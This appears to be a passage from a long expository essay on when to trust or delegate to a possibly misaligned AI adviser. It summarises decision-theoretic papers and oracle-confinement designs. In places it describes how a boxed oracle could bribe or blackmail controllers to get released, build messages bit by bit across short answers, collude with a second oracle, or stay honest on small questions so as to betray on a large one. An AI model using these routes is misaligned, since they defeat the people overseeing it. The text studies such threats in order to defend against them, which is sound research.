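In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) examine when it is worthwhile to delegate decisions to an AI whose aims are uncertain. Acting on an oracle's recommendations without checking them is effectively delegation. The paper describes the AI by its alignment (how close its aims are to the principal's), accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and reach (which options and problems are open to it). Classic models of biased agents assume that the principal knows the bias, which Herrmann and colleagues consider unrealistic for AI. Their framework lets the principal be unsure of the AI's alignment, accuracy and reach, and assign probabilities to them.

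If the adviser and the principal have the same aims, only the adviser's accuracy matters. For this case, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, define deferring to an adviser as preferring to make any decision with the adviser's opinions instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called total trust. A principal totally trusts an adviser if, for any quantity and any threshold, learning that the adviser's estimate is at least that threshold would make the principal's own estimate at least that high.

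A listener can have total trust in an adviser without copying her probabilities. *Local trust*, an essay on the same idea, describes a weather forecaster who is always 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% sure of rain. Her listener thinks the chance of rain is 70% when she says 75%, but averages 75% over all the times she is *at least* 75% sure. If it always rains when she says 100%, she must say 75% five times as often as 100% for both figures to be right.

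A bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't is worth taking only when rain is more than 72% likely. The listener initially thinks rain is 40% likely, so he would decline the bet and make nothing. The forecaster would accept it whenever she is at least 75% sure of rain. Suppose she accepts six times, five when she is 75% sure and one when she is 100% sure. She loses $2 on average on each of the five 75% days, because the true chance of rain is only 70%, and wins $28 on the other, for a profit of $18. Letting her decide is therefore better than deciding without her. But a listener who hears her forecast and then chooses would bet only on the 100% day and make $28. An oracle lets the principal choose in this way, as long as the principal knows how its estimates go wrong.

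Total trust on every question is a demanding requirement. People defer to a weather forecaster about rain but not about share prices, and the essay's version of total trust covers only questions within the expert's field.

### Why nobody should delegate everything

If the adviser's aims can differ too, being willing to delegate every possible decision to it requires near-perfect alignment. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if such a principal learned exactly what the adviser believes and wants, then whenever the principal preferred one act to another, the adviser would have to rank the two acts the same way.

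A single disagreement is enough to build a decision that the principal should not hand over. Suppose a client who knew everything about her fund manager's beliefs and motives would prefer the cheaper of two similar funds, while he prefers the one that pays him commission. Suppose also that he must choose between two plans that have different results only when he has exactly these beliefs and motives, in which case one buys the cheap fund and the other buys the commission fund. He picks the second plan, so she would have done better to choose for herself. The proof needs a wide enough range of possible plans for such a choice to exist. It also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims and maximises expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues admit that real AI systems may not do this, but they argue that opaque systems only make the problem harder.

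This result is about the worst decision that could come up, which most clients will never face. A client who expects a particular mix of decisions can instead ask whether the agent does better on average over that mix. A moderately misaligned agent can pass this test, depending on how the three features trade off.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it earns her 2 on average. Before the decision, Bob can rule out one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he wanted what she wants, letting him decide would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob values an opened box either 4 more than Alice does or 3 less, with equal probability, so his decisions earn her only 1.92. His accuracy adds 0.33 and his bias takes away 0.42, so Alice should keep the decision.

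If Bob only makes a recommendation, she should open the box even when he advises against it, because its contents still average +0.25 in that case. His advice therefore neither helps nor harms her.

### When a misaligned adviser is worth having

An adviser's access to more options can outweigh a bias that its accuracy cannot. In another example from the paper, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, and each meets boxes at random from a list. Alice can reach three boxes, whose contents average 2, 0 and −1.67. She opens only the first two and averages 0.67 per box. Bob can also reach two boxes that she can't, which average 2.5 and 5, and he averages 1.90 per box acting for her. Bob does better too under Herrmann and colleagues' scoring method, which also counts gains missed by leaving a box shut. They note that Bob could charge for his services, which would make him misaligned, and Alice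 would still gladly pay. Counting only payoffs, she comes out ahead if the fee is below 1.23 per box.

We can add other kinds of misalignment to this example. Suppose Bob cares only about the commission he gets for each box he opens, so he opens them all. Or suppose he is hostile, and opens a box only if its average is negative. Then add a sixth box to his list that always loses 100. The table gives Alice's average payoff in each case.

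| Who decides | Without the ruinous box | With the ruinous box |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, with her own three boxes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Bob, who wants what she wants | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Bob, who wants what she wants but charges 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.08 |
| Bob, working for commission | 1.57 | −15.4 |
| Bob, hostile | −0.33 | −16.9 |

Without the ruinous box, Alice should let Bob decide even if she is certain that he works for commission. If he might instead be hostile, she should let him decide only if she is at least 45% sure that he is friendly. When the ruinous box is included, that threshold rises to 95%, and the Bob who works for commission becomes nearly as dangerous as the hostile one because he doesn't care whether she loses 100.

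So a biased adviser can do serious harm. The fee is harmless because it doesn't affect which boxes Bob opens. The commission does affect this, and how much harm it does depends on the worst box he can reach. Herrmann and colleagues warn that greater reach can make things much worse. They also describe the opposite extreme, in which Alice's best option is worse than Bob's worst. Like the chess player whose game is nearly lost, she then gains even if he is trying to hurt her.

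The examples leave out the danger that a biased oracle, when asked for plans, could mention only those that suit it. Bob meets his boxes at random, but an oracle chooses which plans to mention, so the principal cannot treat the mix of problems as given.

### Whether to assume the worst

In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the principal assigns a probability to the adviser being misaligned but not to what a misaligned adviser would do. Herrmann and colleagues' principal assigns probabilities to both. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether anyone can reasonably estimate the probabilities of what a misaligned adviser would do.

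*Worst case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst that people tend to conflate. One applies when something is searching for a way past the principal's defences. If ten smart people check an unaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably find one they miss, even though most possible proposals are harmless. Another reason comes from cryptography. Someone designing a secure channel assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening.

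The essay distinguishes both from cases like AI training, where most of the available outcomes happen to be bad but nobody is choosing the worst. If half the systems that training might produce were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be one half, because nobody is steering training toward a bad one. This supports Dworczak and Smolin's choice not to extend their pessimism to α.

The objection to the worst-case rule is that it throws away usable advice. A commenter on the essay argues that worst-case assumptions usually make a problem impossible, and that the plan that is best in the worst case will mostly be unacceptably bad. Fudenberg and Liang study a designer who lets an AI make decisions, and find that a designer who puts enough weight on the worst case gives the AI no information. The general with a bias of 1/20 never reports truthfully, so his α is zero. The worst-case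 rule would have the principal ignore him completely, even though his coarse reports could supply 81% of what an honest adviser would.

### The doctor's AI with a different fault

The symmetric triage example from the previous section shows that the kind of misalignment matters a great deal. Suppose now that a misaligned AI is biased toward treatment rather than hostile, perhaps because its maker sells the drug. It reports whatever will make the doctor most inclined to treat, regardless of what the scans show.

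She can then believe every low report, because only an honest AI sends them. She has to clip only the high ones, at a level h equal to the average truth behind all the reports above it. An honest AI's reports above h average (1 + h)/2, and the biased AI's true belief averages ½, since it sends a high report in every case. Balancing the two gives

α(1 − h)²/2 = (1 − α)(h − ½), or h = [1 − √(1 − α)]/α.

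At α = 0.9 this puts h at 0.76, almost the same as the upper edge of the trust region for a hostile AI. The doctor discounts "almost certainly ill" about as much as she would with a hostile AI, but she no longer discounts "almost certainly well". The table gives the share of an honest AI's value that she can expect under three assumptions about a misaligned AI's goals. In the middle column she knows that the AI is biased towards either treating or not treating, but she doesn't know which, so she clips both ends.

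| α | Wants treatment | Favours one side, unknown which | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 31% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 47% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 77% | 74% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 87% | 85% | 75% |

If a misaligned AI is known to favour treatment, there is no threshold of α below which its advice is worthless. Even at α = 0.25 the doctor keeps 14% of the AI's value, because a report that the patient is well must be honest. At α = 0.5, the possibility of misalignment removes two thirds of the AI's value if the misaligned AI favours treatment, and all of it if the misaligned AI is hostile.

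The middle column matters for oracles because a principal may know what sort of aims a system could have without knowing which it has. Dworczak and Smolin cite Frankel (2014), who took the worst case only over a known set of aims the adviser might have. They also describe a 2025 model by Alonso and Padró i Miquel in which two opposed interest groups can tamper with public information. Citizens in that model take intermediate messages at face value and treat anything more extreme as the nearest endpoint, much as the doctor does. A doctor who is unsure of the direction of the bias gets a rule with the same shape as the worst-case rule but a wider trust region (0.19 to 0.81 at α = 0.9, compared with 0.24 to 0.76).

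These figures also show how much a doctor loses by misjudging what is wrong with the AI. At α = 0.9, if she uses the worst-case rule on an AI that is only biased toward treatment, she gets 72% of its value instead of 77%. If she clips only the high reports and the AI turns out to be hostile, she gets 42%, when the worst-case rule would have guaranteed 56%. At α = 0.75, she loses 15 points by the first mistake and 53 by the second, which leaves her at −33%, much worse off than with no AI.

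If she has to pick one of the two rules, the choice depends on how likely she thinks it is that a misaligned AI is hostile and not just biased toward treatment. She should pick the worst-case rule if that probability is above about one in four at α = 0.9, or about one in five at α = 0.75. Assuming the worst loses little value when α is high. It loses much more when α is near ½, because the rule then ignores an adviser who could still supply nearly a third of an honest one's value.

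To justify a rule milder than the worst-case one, the principal needs evidence about what a misaligned adviser would want. A client can ask how a fund manager is paid, and a minister knows which service a general belongs to, but an oracle's aims come from its training, and no contract states them. It also matters which outcomes the adviser can bring about, because the Bob who worked for commission was a good adviser until he could reach the ruinous box.

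## Limiting what the adviser sees and says

Alice could have safely hired the Bob who worked for commission if she had kept the ruinous box off his list. So far the principal's main defence has been to act less strongly on the advice, but they can also reduce the harm that bad advice can do by restricting what information the adviser gets or what answers it can give. Because the simplest rule's threshold is L/(G+L), reducing the possible loss L lets them use an adviser they trust less. These restrictions usually shrink the gain G from an honest adviser too, so they are worth imposing only if they shrink L by a larger proportion.

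### Letting a doubtful AI choose the patients

The June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*, by Fudenberg and Liang, works this out for a health service choosing who gets a risky treatment. Treating a patient gains 1 if the patient benefits and loses 1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated gains nothing. The service knows what share of each age group would benefit, but not which patients. An AI may be able to identify them from scans or genetic markers. The AI chooses the patients itself, so there is no report for a doctor to clip.

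The service sets two limits beforehand. It fixes the treatment rate, the share of each group that gets the treatment, and the AI chooses who in the group gets it. An auditor can check the rate by counting treatments, even if nobody can follow the AI's reasoning. The service also restricts the AI's information so that any subgroup the AI can pick out has a success rate within a known range. For example, it could withhold some test results or replace exact measurements with broad bands.

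Every choice of limits has a best case and a worst case. In the best case, the AI is aligned and its information distinguishes patients who benefit from those who don't as sharply as the limits allow. In the worst case, the AI is hostile and has the information most useful for choosing the wrong patients. The service gives the worst case a weight η, between 0 and 1, and the best case 1 − η. This resembles Dworczak and Smolin's score with η in place of 1 − α, but η also covers doubt about the information. An aligned AI with useless scans would fall short of the best case, so setting η to the probability that the AI is hostile overstates what an aligned AI would deliver.

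Fudenberg and Liang's example, scaled up to whole numbers of people, has 900 patients aged 18 to 39, of whom 400 would benefit from treatment. Without the AI, the service should treat nobody, because treating everyone would gain 400 and lose 500. If the AI sees everything and picks 400 patients, an aligned AI gains 400 and a hostile one loses 400. Fixing the rate helps a little, since a hostile AI that could choose the number would treat all 500 patients who don't benefit. Lowering the rate to 100 patients cuts both the possible gain and the possible loss to 100, so whatever the rate, the AI is worth using only if η is below ½.

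Now suppose the service restricts the AI's information so that at least a third of the patients benefit in any subgroup it can pick out, and fixes the number of treatments at 150. An aligned AI can find 150 patients who all benefit. It could not find more, because 250 of the remaining 750 would benefit, which is exactly the one-third minimum. A hostile AI can at worst pick 150 patients of whom 50 benefit and 100 don't, for a net loss of 50. The service can now gain three times as much as it can lose. If η is 5/8, the AI with full information scores (3/8 × 400) − (5/8 × 400) = −100, and the restricted AI scores (3/8 × 150) − (5/8 × 50) = 25.

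These are the best possible limits for that value of η. For a group in which a share p benefits, with p below ½, the best minimum success rate is

1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)),

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula to the same 900 patients.

| Weight on the worst case (η) | Minimum success rate in any subgroup | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 400 | +400 | −400 |
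| 0.50 | 25% | 229 | +229 | −112 |
| 0.625 | 33% | 150 | +150 | −50 |
| 0.75 | 39% | 78 | +78 | −17 |
| 0.90 | AI not used | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI with full information would be worth nothing to this service at η = 0.5, and worse than nothing above that. Restricting its information keeps it worth using until η reaches 0.9. But it helps fewer people as doubt grows. At η = 0.75, an aligned AI would find 78 of the 400 patients who could benefit.

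### Why the information is restricted on one side only

The service in the example sets a minimum success rate but no maximum. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this is the best form of restriction whenever fewer than half of a group would benefit. A hostile AI that knows some patients are certain to benefit can at worst pass them over, which does no harm because they would have gone without treatment anyway. But if it knows which patients are certain to be harmed, it can fill the treatment places with them. An honest AI would use the same knowledge to avoid those patients, so the service restricts that knowledge more tightly as η rises instead of always withholding it.

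The reasoning reverses when more than half of a group would benefit. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients aged 40 to 75 would benefit. Without the AI, the service should treat everyone, for a gain of 400, so the AI should choose whom to leave out. The service should let the AI learn who is certain to be harmed, but limit what it can learn about who is certain to benefit, because a hostile AI would leave those patients out. If no subgroup can have a success rate above 80% and the AI leaves out 125 patients, an aligned AI chooses 125 who would be harmed, which raises the gain to 525. A hostile AI chooses 100 who would benefit and 25 who would be harmed, which lowers the gain to 325.

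### Why delegation starts with the uncertain cases

As a service gradually gains confidence in the AI, it should delegate first in the groups whose success rates are closest to ½, where a patient's outcome is hardest to predict. These groups come first because the minimum success rate can't be higher than the group's average. If 4/9 of a group would benefit, the service can restrict the AI's information until even a hostile AI's choices do almost as well as that average. But if only a tenth would benefit, a hostile AI can choose patients who nearly always come to harm, even under the tightest restriction.

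The simplest rule gives the point at which delegation becomes worthwhile. Suppose a very cautious service raises the minimum almost to the group's average and lets the AI choose a handful of patients. Each choice gains 1 in the best case and loses 1 − 2p in the worst. For patients aged 18 to 39, the loss is 1/9, so L/(G+L) is 0.1, and the service should use the AI if it gives the best case a weight above 0.1. For patients over 75, a tenth of whom would benefit, the loss is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.44. For patients aged 40 to 75, leaving one patient out gains 1 or loses 0.4, so the threshold is 0.29. All three thresholds are below the ½ that the service would need if it gave the AI full information.

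Comparing success rates with ½ assumes that harm and benefit count equally. If harm counts for more, the service needs a success rate above ½ to treat anyone. Fudenberg and Liang then order the groups by their distance from that higher rate, adjusted for how far each group's rate could move.

### What changed between the two versions

In the September 2025 version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang had the AI report how likely patients with each attribute were to benefit, and the service treated everyone whose reported chance was at least one half. The reports had to agree with the known averages, but a hostile AI could still lie. Suppose that 40% of patients would benefit and the AI's information separates them perfectly from the other 60%. The AI reports that two thirds of the 60% would benefit and that none of the 40% would. This agrees with the known average, so nobody detects the lie,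 and the service treats exactly the patients who wouldn't benefit. With a fixed treatment rate, as in the 2026 version, a hostile AI could choose only 40% of patients. Fudenberg and Liang now argue that fixing rates is never worse than relying on such reports.

The earlier version's main defence was to give the AI only attributes that single out a small part of the population. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI can distinguish only 1% from the other 99%, it can cause at most 1% to get a treatment they don't need. The defence fails when about half need treatment, because the AI can then persuade the service to treat either the 1% or the 99%. Limiting how informative the inputs are was only an extension in 2025 but is now central to the paper.

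Both versions assume that the service knows how much its information could reveal to the AI. This is a strong assumption about a superhuman system, which might find a pattern in scans that doctors consider uninformative. The model also requires many similar cases with known averages. A government deciding once whether to go to war has no equivalent of a fixed treatment rate, so it has to restrict the adviser's answers instead.

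### Why confinement is not enough

An oracle that can only answer questions can still influence its readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) draws on *Thinking Inside the Box* to list what a capable oracle might do with answers alone. It could pretend to be benevolent, bribe or blackmail its controllers, or give advice whose effects eventually lead to its release. The paper also mentions informal experiments in which a person playing the oracle talked another, playing its supervisor, into releasing it surprisingly often.

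Armstrong and O'Rourke pessimistically assume that at least one possible answer leads to the oracle's release, and that release brings it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an oracle that maximises its reward will find that answer and give it. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose one design that removes the reward for such an answer and another that removes it from the answers the oracle can give.

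### Predictions that change what they predict

Even an oracle with no interest in escaping can do harm if it is rewarded for accuracy. Rubi and Johannes's *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction would come true. A reward for accuracy therefore doesn't settle which one the oracle makes. An oracle that takes the effects of its answers into account also has a reason to make the world more predictable, and Rubi and Johannes note that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead.

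Researchers call predictions that affect their own outcomes performative. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which no accurate prediction exists. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. If the oracle predicts 90%, the patient gets extra care and the chance falls to 20%. If it predicts 20%, the patient gets ordinary care and the chance is 90%.

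The most accurate prediction is exactly 70%, because it is the highest that does not trigger extra care. It is off by 20 percentage points, while a prediction just above 70% would be off by 50. So an oracle that maximises accuracy reports 70%, and 900 of every 1,000 such patients die.

### An oracle with nothing to gain from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle has answered, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Occasionally an "erasure" happens instead. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

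R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate. An example is −(F − o)². If F is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an answer of 5 scores −25 for certain and an answer of 10 scores −50 on average.

The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle cannot raise its reward by influencing readers, because the reward is zero whenever there are readers. In the intensive care example, suppose a patient given ordinary care has a 90% chance of dying. The oracle predicts 90%, because the patient would get ordinary care if nobody read the prediction. Doctors read it and give extra care, and the chance falls to 20%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants a warning that prevents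 what it predicts, and that an oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its answers has reason to avoid such warnings.

Erasing predictions does harm when the advice matters. If 1% of predictions are erased, 10 of every 1,000 patients get ordinary care and on average 9 of them die, compared with 2 if they had received extra care. Total deaths are about 207, compared with 900 under the oracle that maximises accuracy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the AI plans with, so every real patient could get a prediction.

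Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If investors and consumers saw it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from erased cases, and its error on them fell to zero. Its published predictions stayed wrong, as intended. For example, if a company would earn 6 when the prediction is erased, publishing a prediction of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published predictions would instead predict 10.5, which would be accurate once published because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

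### How the counterfactual design can fail

The guarantee depends on the hidden answer having no effect on the world. If an answer is erased and impatient operators ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer must account for people reading the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. Rubi and Johannes expect this rule to be hard to keep, because people who want an answer will rephrase the question and ask again.

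Rubi and Johannes also describe two hypothetical companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, but accounts for people reading the other's. If investors respond in the same way to either oracle, each one predicts 4.2 plus 60% of whatever the other predicts. Their predictions are consistent only if both are 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that the design was meant to prevent.

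One could instead ask an oracle to predict a world in which it doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes object that people in that world would want to build an oracle and ask it the same question. A world in which nobody *can* build one would differ so much from ours that predictions about it would often be of little use. They might still include useful research on making AI safe, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. Rubi and Johannes also don't know how anyone could train an oracle to make such predictions.

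A hidden goal is a more serious problem for the principal. The design removes the reward for manipulating readers, but training may produce an oracle that cares about something other than the reward. If 1% of answers are erased, people still read the other 99%, and the design doesn't limit how long or persuasive those are. Rubi and Johannes warn that an oracle is no safer if it predicts a hypothetical world but uses the prediction to influence the real one. Their ideal is an oracle that ignores all the effects of its predictions, but they think one is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely. So the counterfactual design lowers the chance of one kind of manipulation, but the principal still can't treat α as 1.

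The design also limits which questions the principal can ask. An automatic system must be able to score the answer, so the question needs a precisely defined outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is whether a medical treatment will work, which the oracle has an incentive to answer well only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. A request for a new strategy doesn't qualify, because after an erasure nobody has read the strategy, so nobody can carry it out and produce a result to score. A government could ask how many ships a rival would build by 2030 if the government never saw the forecast, but it could not ask how to respond. *Contest*, a post offering a prize for good questions to put to these oracles, adds that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it, and that long discussions to clarify it are not possible.

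### An oracle that can only pick from a list

In the low-bandwidth design, the principal writes a list of acceptable answers and the oracle picks one. A list of N answers lets the oracle transmit at most log₂N bits of information, which is one bit for yes or no and five bits for a list of 32. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a list of companies and the question of whose shares will do best over the next week. If the list has N companies and the chosen one comes in r-th place, the reward is

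R = (N − r)/(N − 1).

With five companies, picking the best one earns 1, the second best 0.75, and the worst 0.

This design protects the principal from a hidden goal in a way that the counterfactual oracle does not, because a single answer can do no more harm than the worst item on the list. Suppose a foundation has a list of 32 research projects, any of which it would be willing to fund. The best is worth 100, the worst is worth nothing, and the average is 10. Compared with choosing at random, following an aligned oracle gains 90 and following a hostile one loses 10, so the advice is worth taking if α is above 0.1. The earlier plan also had 90 to gain, but it needed an α above 0.91 because a hostile oracle could hide a loss of 900 in it. The threshold is lower here because the foundation examines the projects before it asks.

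The foundation still has to decide how to reward the oracle, since it won't know how the rejected projects would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. They allow the comparison to be entirely subjective, which widens the range of questions the oracle can be asked but rewards it for picking the project that will most impress the judges.

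### What a short answer can still do

People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can be self-fulfilling. Suppose that, among the same 26 companies earning between 0 and 25, being named the most profitable raises a company's profit by 30%. If the oracle names no company, the one that earns 25 comes first. But a company that would have earned 20 earns 26 if named, which puts it first. The oracle can therefore name any of the six companies that would have earned 20 or more and be correct. All six answers earn the full reward, so an oracle can follow a hidden preference among them without losing any reward.

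Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. Asking which of 32 compounds binds to a certain protein is safe in this sense, but asking which of 32 companies investors will favour is not. A principal could also combine the two designs by having the oracle choose from a list and rewarding it only after erasures. The oracle would then get the full reward only for choosing the company that earns 25.

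Influence can also build up over many answers. A five-bit answer can encode one letter of the alphabet, so a hundred of them could spell out a short message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer, when the principal trusts messages of only five. The principal could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, but the two oracles could cooperate to deliver a dangerous whole, even though each half may be harmless. They propose checking and rewarding each half before asking for the next, which works only if the principal can check half an answer by itself.

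Both designs also require the reward to be episodic, meaning that the oracle optimizes only the reward for its current answer. An oracle with a lasting hidden goal breaks this condition and could give a series of safe answers that together lead to its release. The principal's protection then depends on how many answers they act on. Ten choices from a list of 32 allow 32¹⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, too many for anyone to examine in advance.

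A low-bandwidth oracle also can't suggest anything that isn't already on the list, so it can choose between a general's plans but can't draw up one that the general has missed. A longer, more detailed list can make the oracle more useful, but checking that every item is safe becomes harder for the principal.

### Asking what each action would lead to

A principal deciding what to do could ask the oracle for a separate prediction for each available action. This only partly solves the problem of performative predictions. Once the action is fixed, the prediction no longer changes the outcome, but the oracle can still influence which action the principal takes, and nobody tests its predictions about the actions not taken.

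Hudson shows this with the same intensive care unit. An honest oracle would predict a 90% chance of death with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. The unit would give extra care, and the oracle's average squared error would be 0.16. A dishonest oracle could predict 90% with ordinary care and 95% with extra care. The unit would then give ordinary care, and the oracle's error would be only 0.09, because an outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance. Othman and Sandholm had proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a principal relying on a single predictor will take the action they would prefer if they knew the truth.

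Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each one by its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the unit towards a more predictable outcome no longer improves a predictor's score, because it helps the others just as much. Lying about an action also becomes risky. Suppose one predictor falsely predicts a 95% chance of death with extra care and another honestly predicts 20%. The unit follows the more optimistic prediction and gives extra care. The honest predictor's average squared error is 0.16 and the other's is 0.72, so the honest one scores better. If a predictor were too optimistic about a bad treatment, the unit would try it and the result would expose the error. Hudson proves that the principal's best action is chosen in every equilibrium, and that only this kind of zero-sum scoring achieves this. In experiments in a toy environment, models trained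 this way did not learn to manipulate outcomes, and models that had already learned to do so largely stopped.

The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and cares only about its own score. The second assumption matters most when the predictors may be misaligned. Their scores always add up to zero, so two predictors with a shared hidden goal lose nothing overall by telling the same lie. Two copies of the same oracle would probably have the same goals.

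## What a good track record proves

The threshold for following a plan, the doctor's trust region and the list of safe answers all need a value for α, and so far we have assumed the principal has one. In practice they would start with a guess, based on how developers train such systems and how often similar ones have misbehaved, and revise it as the oracle's answers turned out well or badly. How much good answers should raise α depends on how often a misaligned adviser would have given bad ones, which the principal can't observe.

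### Updating on sound answers

Suppose the principal starts at α = 0.8 and the oracle gives 20 answers that all prove sound. An aligned oracle would always do this. If a misaligned one betrays the principal with probability b each time, it gets through n answers without a betrayal with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. By Bayes's rule, n sound answers raise α to

α / (α + (1 − α)(1 − b)ⁿ).

If b is 0.1, a misaligned oracle would give 20 sound answers in a row only 12% of the time, so α rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.12), or about 0.97. If b is 0.01, it would do so 82% of the time, and α rises only to 0.83. If b is zero, α stays at 0.8. The third column of the table applies each result to the triage doctor, who could guarantee herself 30% of her AI's value at α = 0.8.

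| Chance of betrayal each time (b) | α after 20 sound answers | Share of the AI's value the doctor can guarantee | Sound answers needed to reach α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 84% | 31 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 37% | 320 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 30% | no number is enough |

The principal doesn't know b either. Suppose they think a misaligned oracle is equally likely to have any of the three values in the table. Twenty sound answers then raise α from 0.8 to 0.86, and no record, however long, can raise it above 0.92, because they think a third of misaligned oracles would never betray anyone on questions like these. A long record can raise α from 0.8 to 0.99 only if the principal thinks that fewer than about 4% of misaligned oracles would never betray anyone on such questions.

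A track record also counts unnoticed betrayals as sound answers. If a misaligned oracle betrays the principal one time in ten and the principal catches one betrayal in ten, the principal sees a betrayal in only about one answer in a hundred, and the record is only as strong as evidence as the one in the second row of the table. Betrayals are likely to go unnoticed when the advice is superhuman, because a plan's hidden flaw may take years to appear.

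Bad answers are ambiguous too, since an aligned oracle can make mistakes. Suppose it is wrong 5% of the time, and a misaligned oracle makes the same mistakes in addition to its betrayals. If b is 0.1, one bad answer lowers α from 0.8 to 0.58, and it takes 11 sound answers to bring α back to 0.8. If b is 0.01, one bad answer lowers α only to 0.77, because the answer was probably a mistake rather than a betrayal.

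### Why an enemy tells the truth about small things

A misaligned adviser with a plan would not betray the principal at the same rate on every question. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy and faces decisions of varying importance. The sender can show reliability only through actions, so an enemy has a reason to report accurately on small matters to make the receiver believe a lie on a large one, as a double agent might pass on true but minor secrets.

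A game with two decisions shows how this works. In each decision, the principal judges a claim, such as that a rival is bluffing, which is equally likely to be true or false. The principal chooses a probability y that the claim is true and loses (y − t)² times the importance of the decision, where t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The adviser knows the truth. A friend reports it, and an enemy gains whatever the principal loses. After the first decision, the principal learns whether the report was true. The principal starts at α = 0.8.

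In the second round, an enemy has no reputation left to protect, so it lies. The principal allows for this by treating the report as 80% reliable, so a lie causes a loss of 0.8², or 0.64, times the importance of the decision. If the enemy had already exposed itself, the principal would ignore it, choose ½ and lose only 0.25 times the importance. Reaching the second round unexposed is therefore worth 0.39 times that round's importance to the enemy.

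To reach the second decision without being exposed, the enemy has to give up a lie in the first round that would harm a fully trusting principal by an amount equal to the first decision's importance. If the first decision is less than 0.39 times as important as the second, the enemy tells the truth. The principal can work this out, so they are right to believe the first report and to learn nothing about the adviser from it. If the two decisions are closer in importance, the enemy lies some of the time, at a rate that makes lying and telling the truth equally good for the enemy.

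| Importance of the first decision relative to the second | Chance that an enemy lies the first time | α after a true first report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 or less | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 59% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.96 |
| 1.25 or more | 100% | 1.00 |

A correct answer is strong evidence that an oracle is friendly only if a hostile oracle would have considered that decision worth lying about. A hundred correct answers about shipping costs are therefore almost no evidence of how the same oracle would advise on a war. A friendly oracle can't prove itself on small matters, because a hostile one would give the same answers.

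The principal still benefits, because even an enemy gives true answers on small matters. Sobel uses the same incentive to explain why people can sustain long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But if a government asks an oracle routine questions for years before consulting it on one great decision, a hostile oracle has a strong reason to wait until that decision to lie. A true answer would prove more if the government asked the great question first, but the government would have to act on that answer while α was still 0.8.

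Only an adviser with a lasting goal can be this patient. Armstrong and O'Rourke's safe designs assume an oracle that cares only about its current answer. Such an oracle would lose nothing by lying at the first opportunity, so a long record of sound answers would be good evidence that it had no wish to lie. But the principal would first have to know that the oracle had no lasting goal, which is part of what they hoped to learn from the record.

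A biased adviser's record has a similar gap. Twenty good recommendations from a fund manager are no evidence about whether commissions bias his advice if none of the funds he was choosing between paid him a commission.

### Tests that look like the real thing

A principal can test an AI on a simulated large decision without taking a large risk. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out what such tests can achieve. Their principal must decide whether to use an AI for a task that it can do well or badly. With the figures from the simplest rule, the principal gains 10 if the AI does the task well and loses 90 if it does it badly, so they should use the AI only if α is above 0.9.

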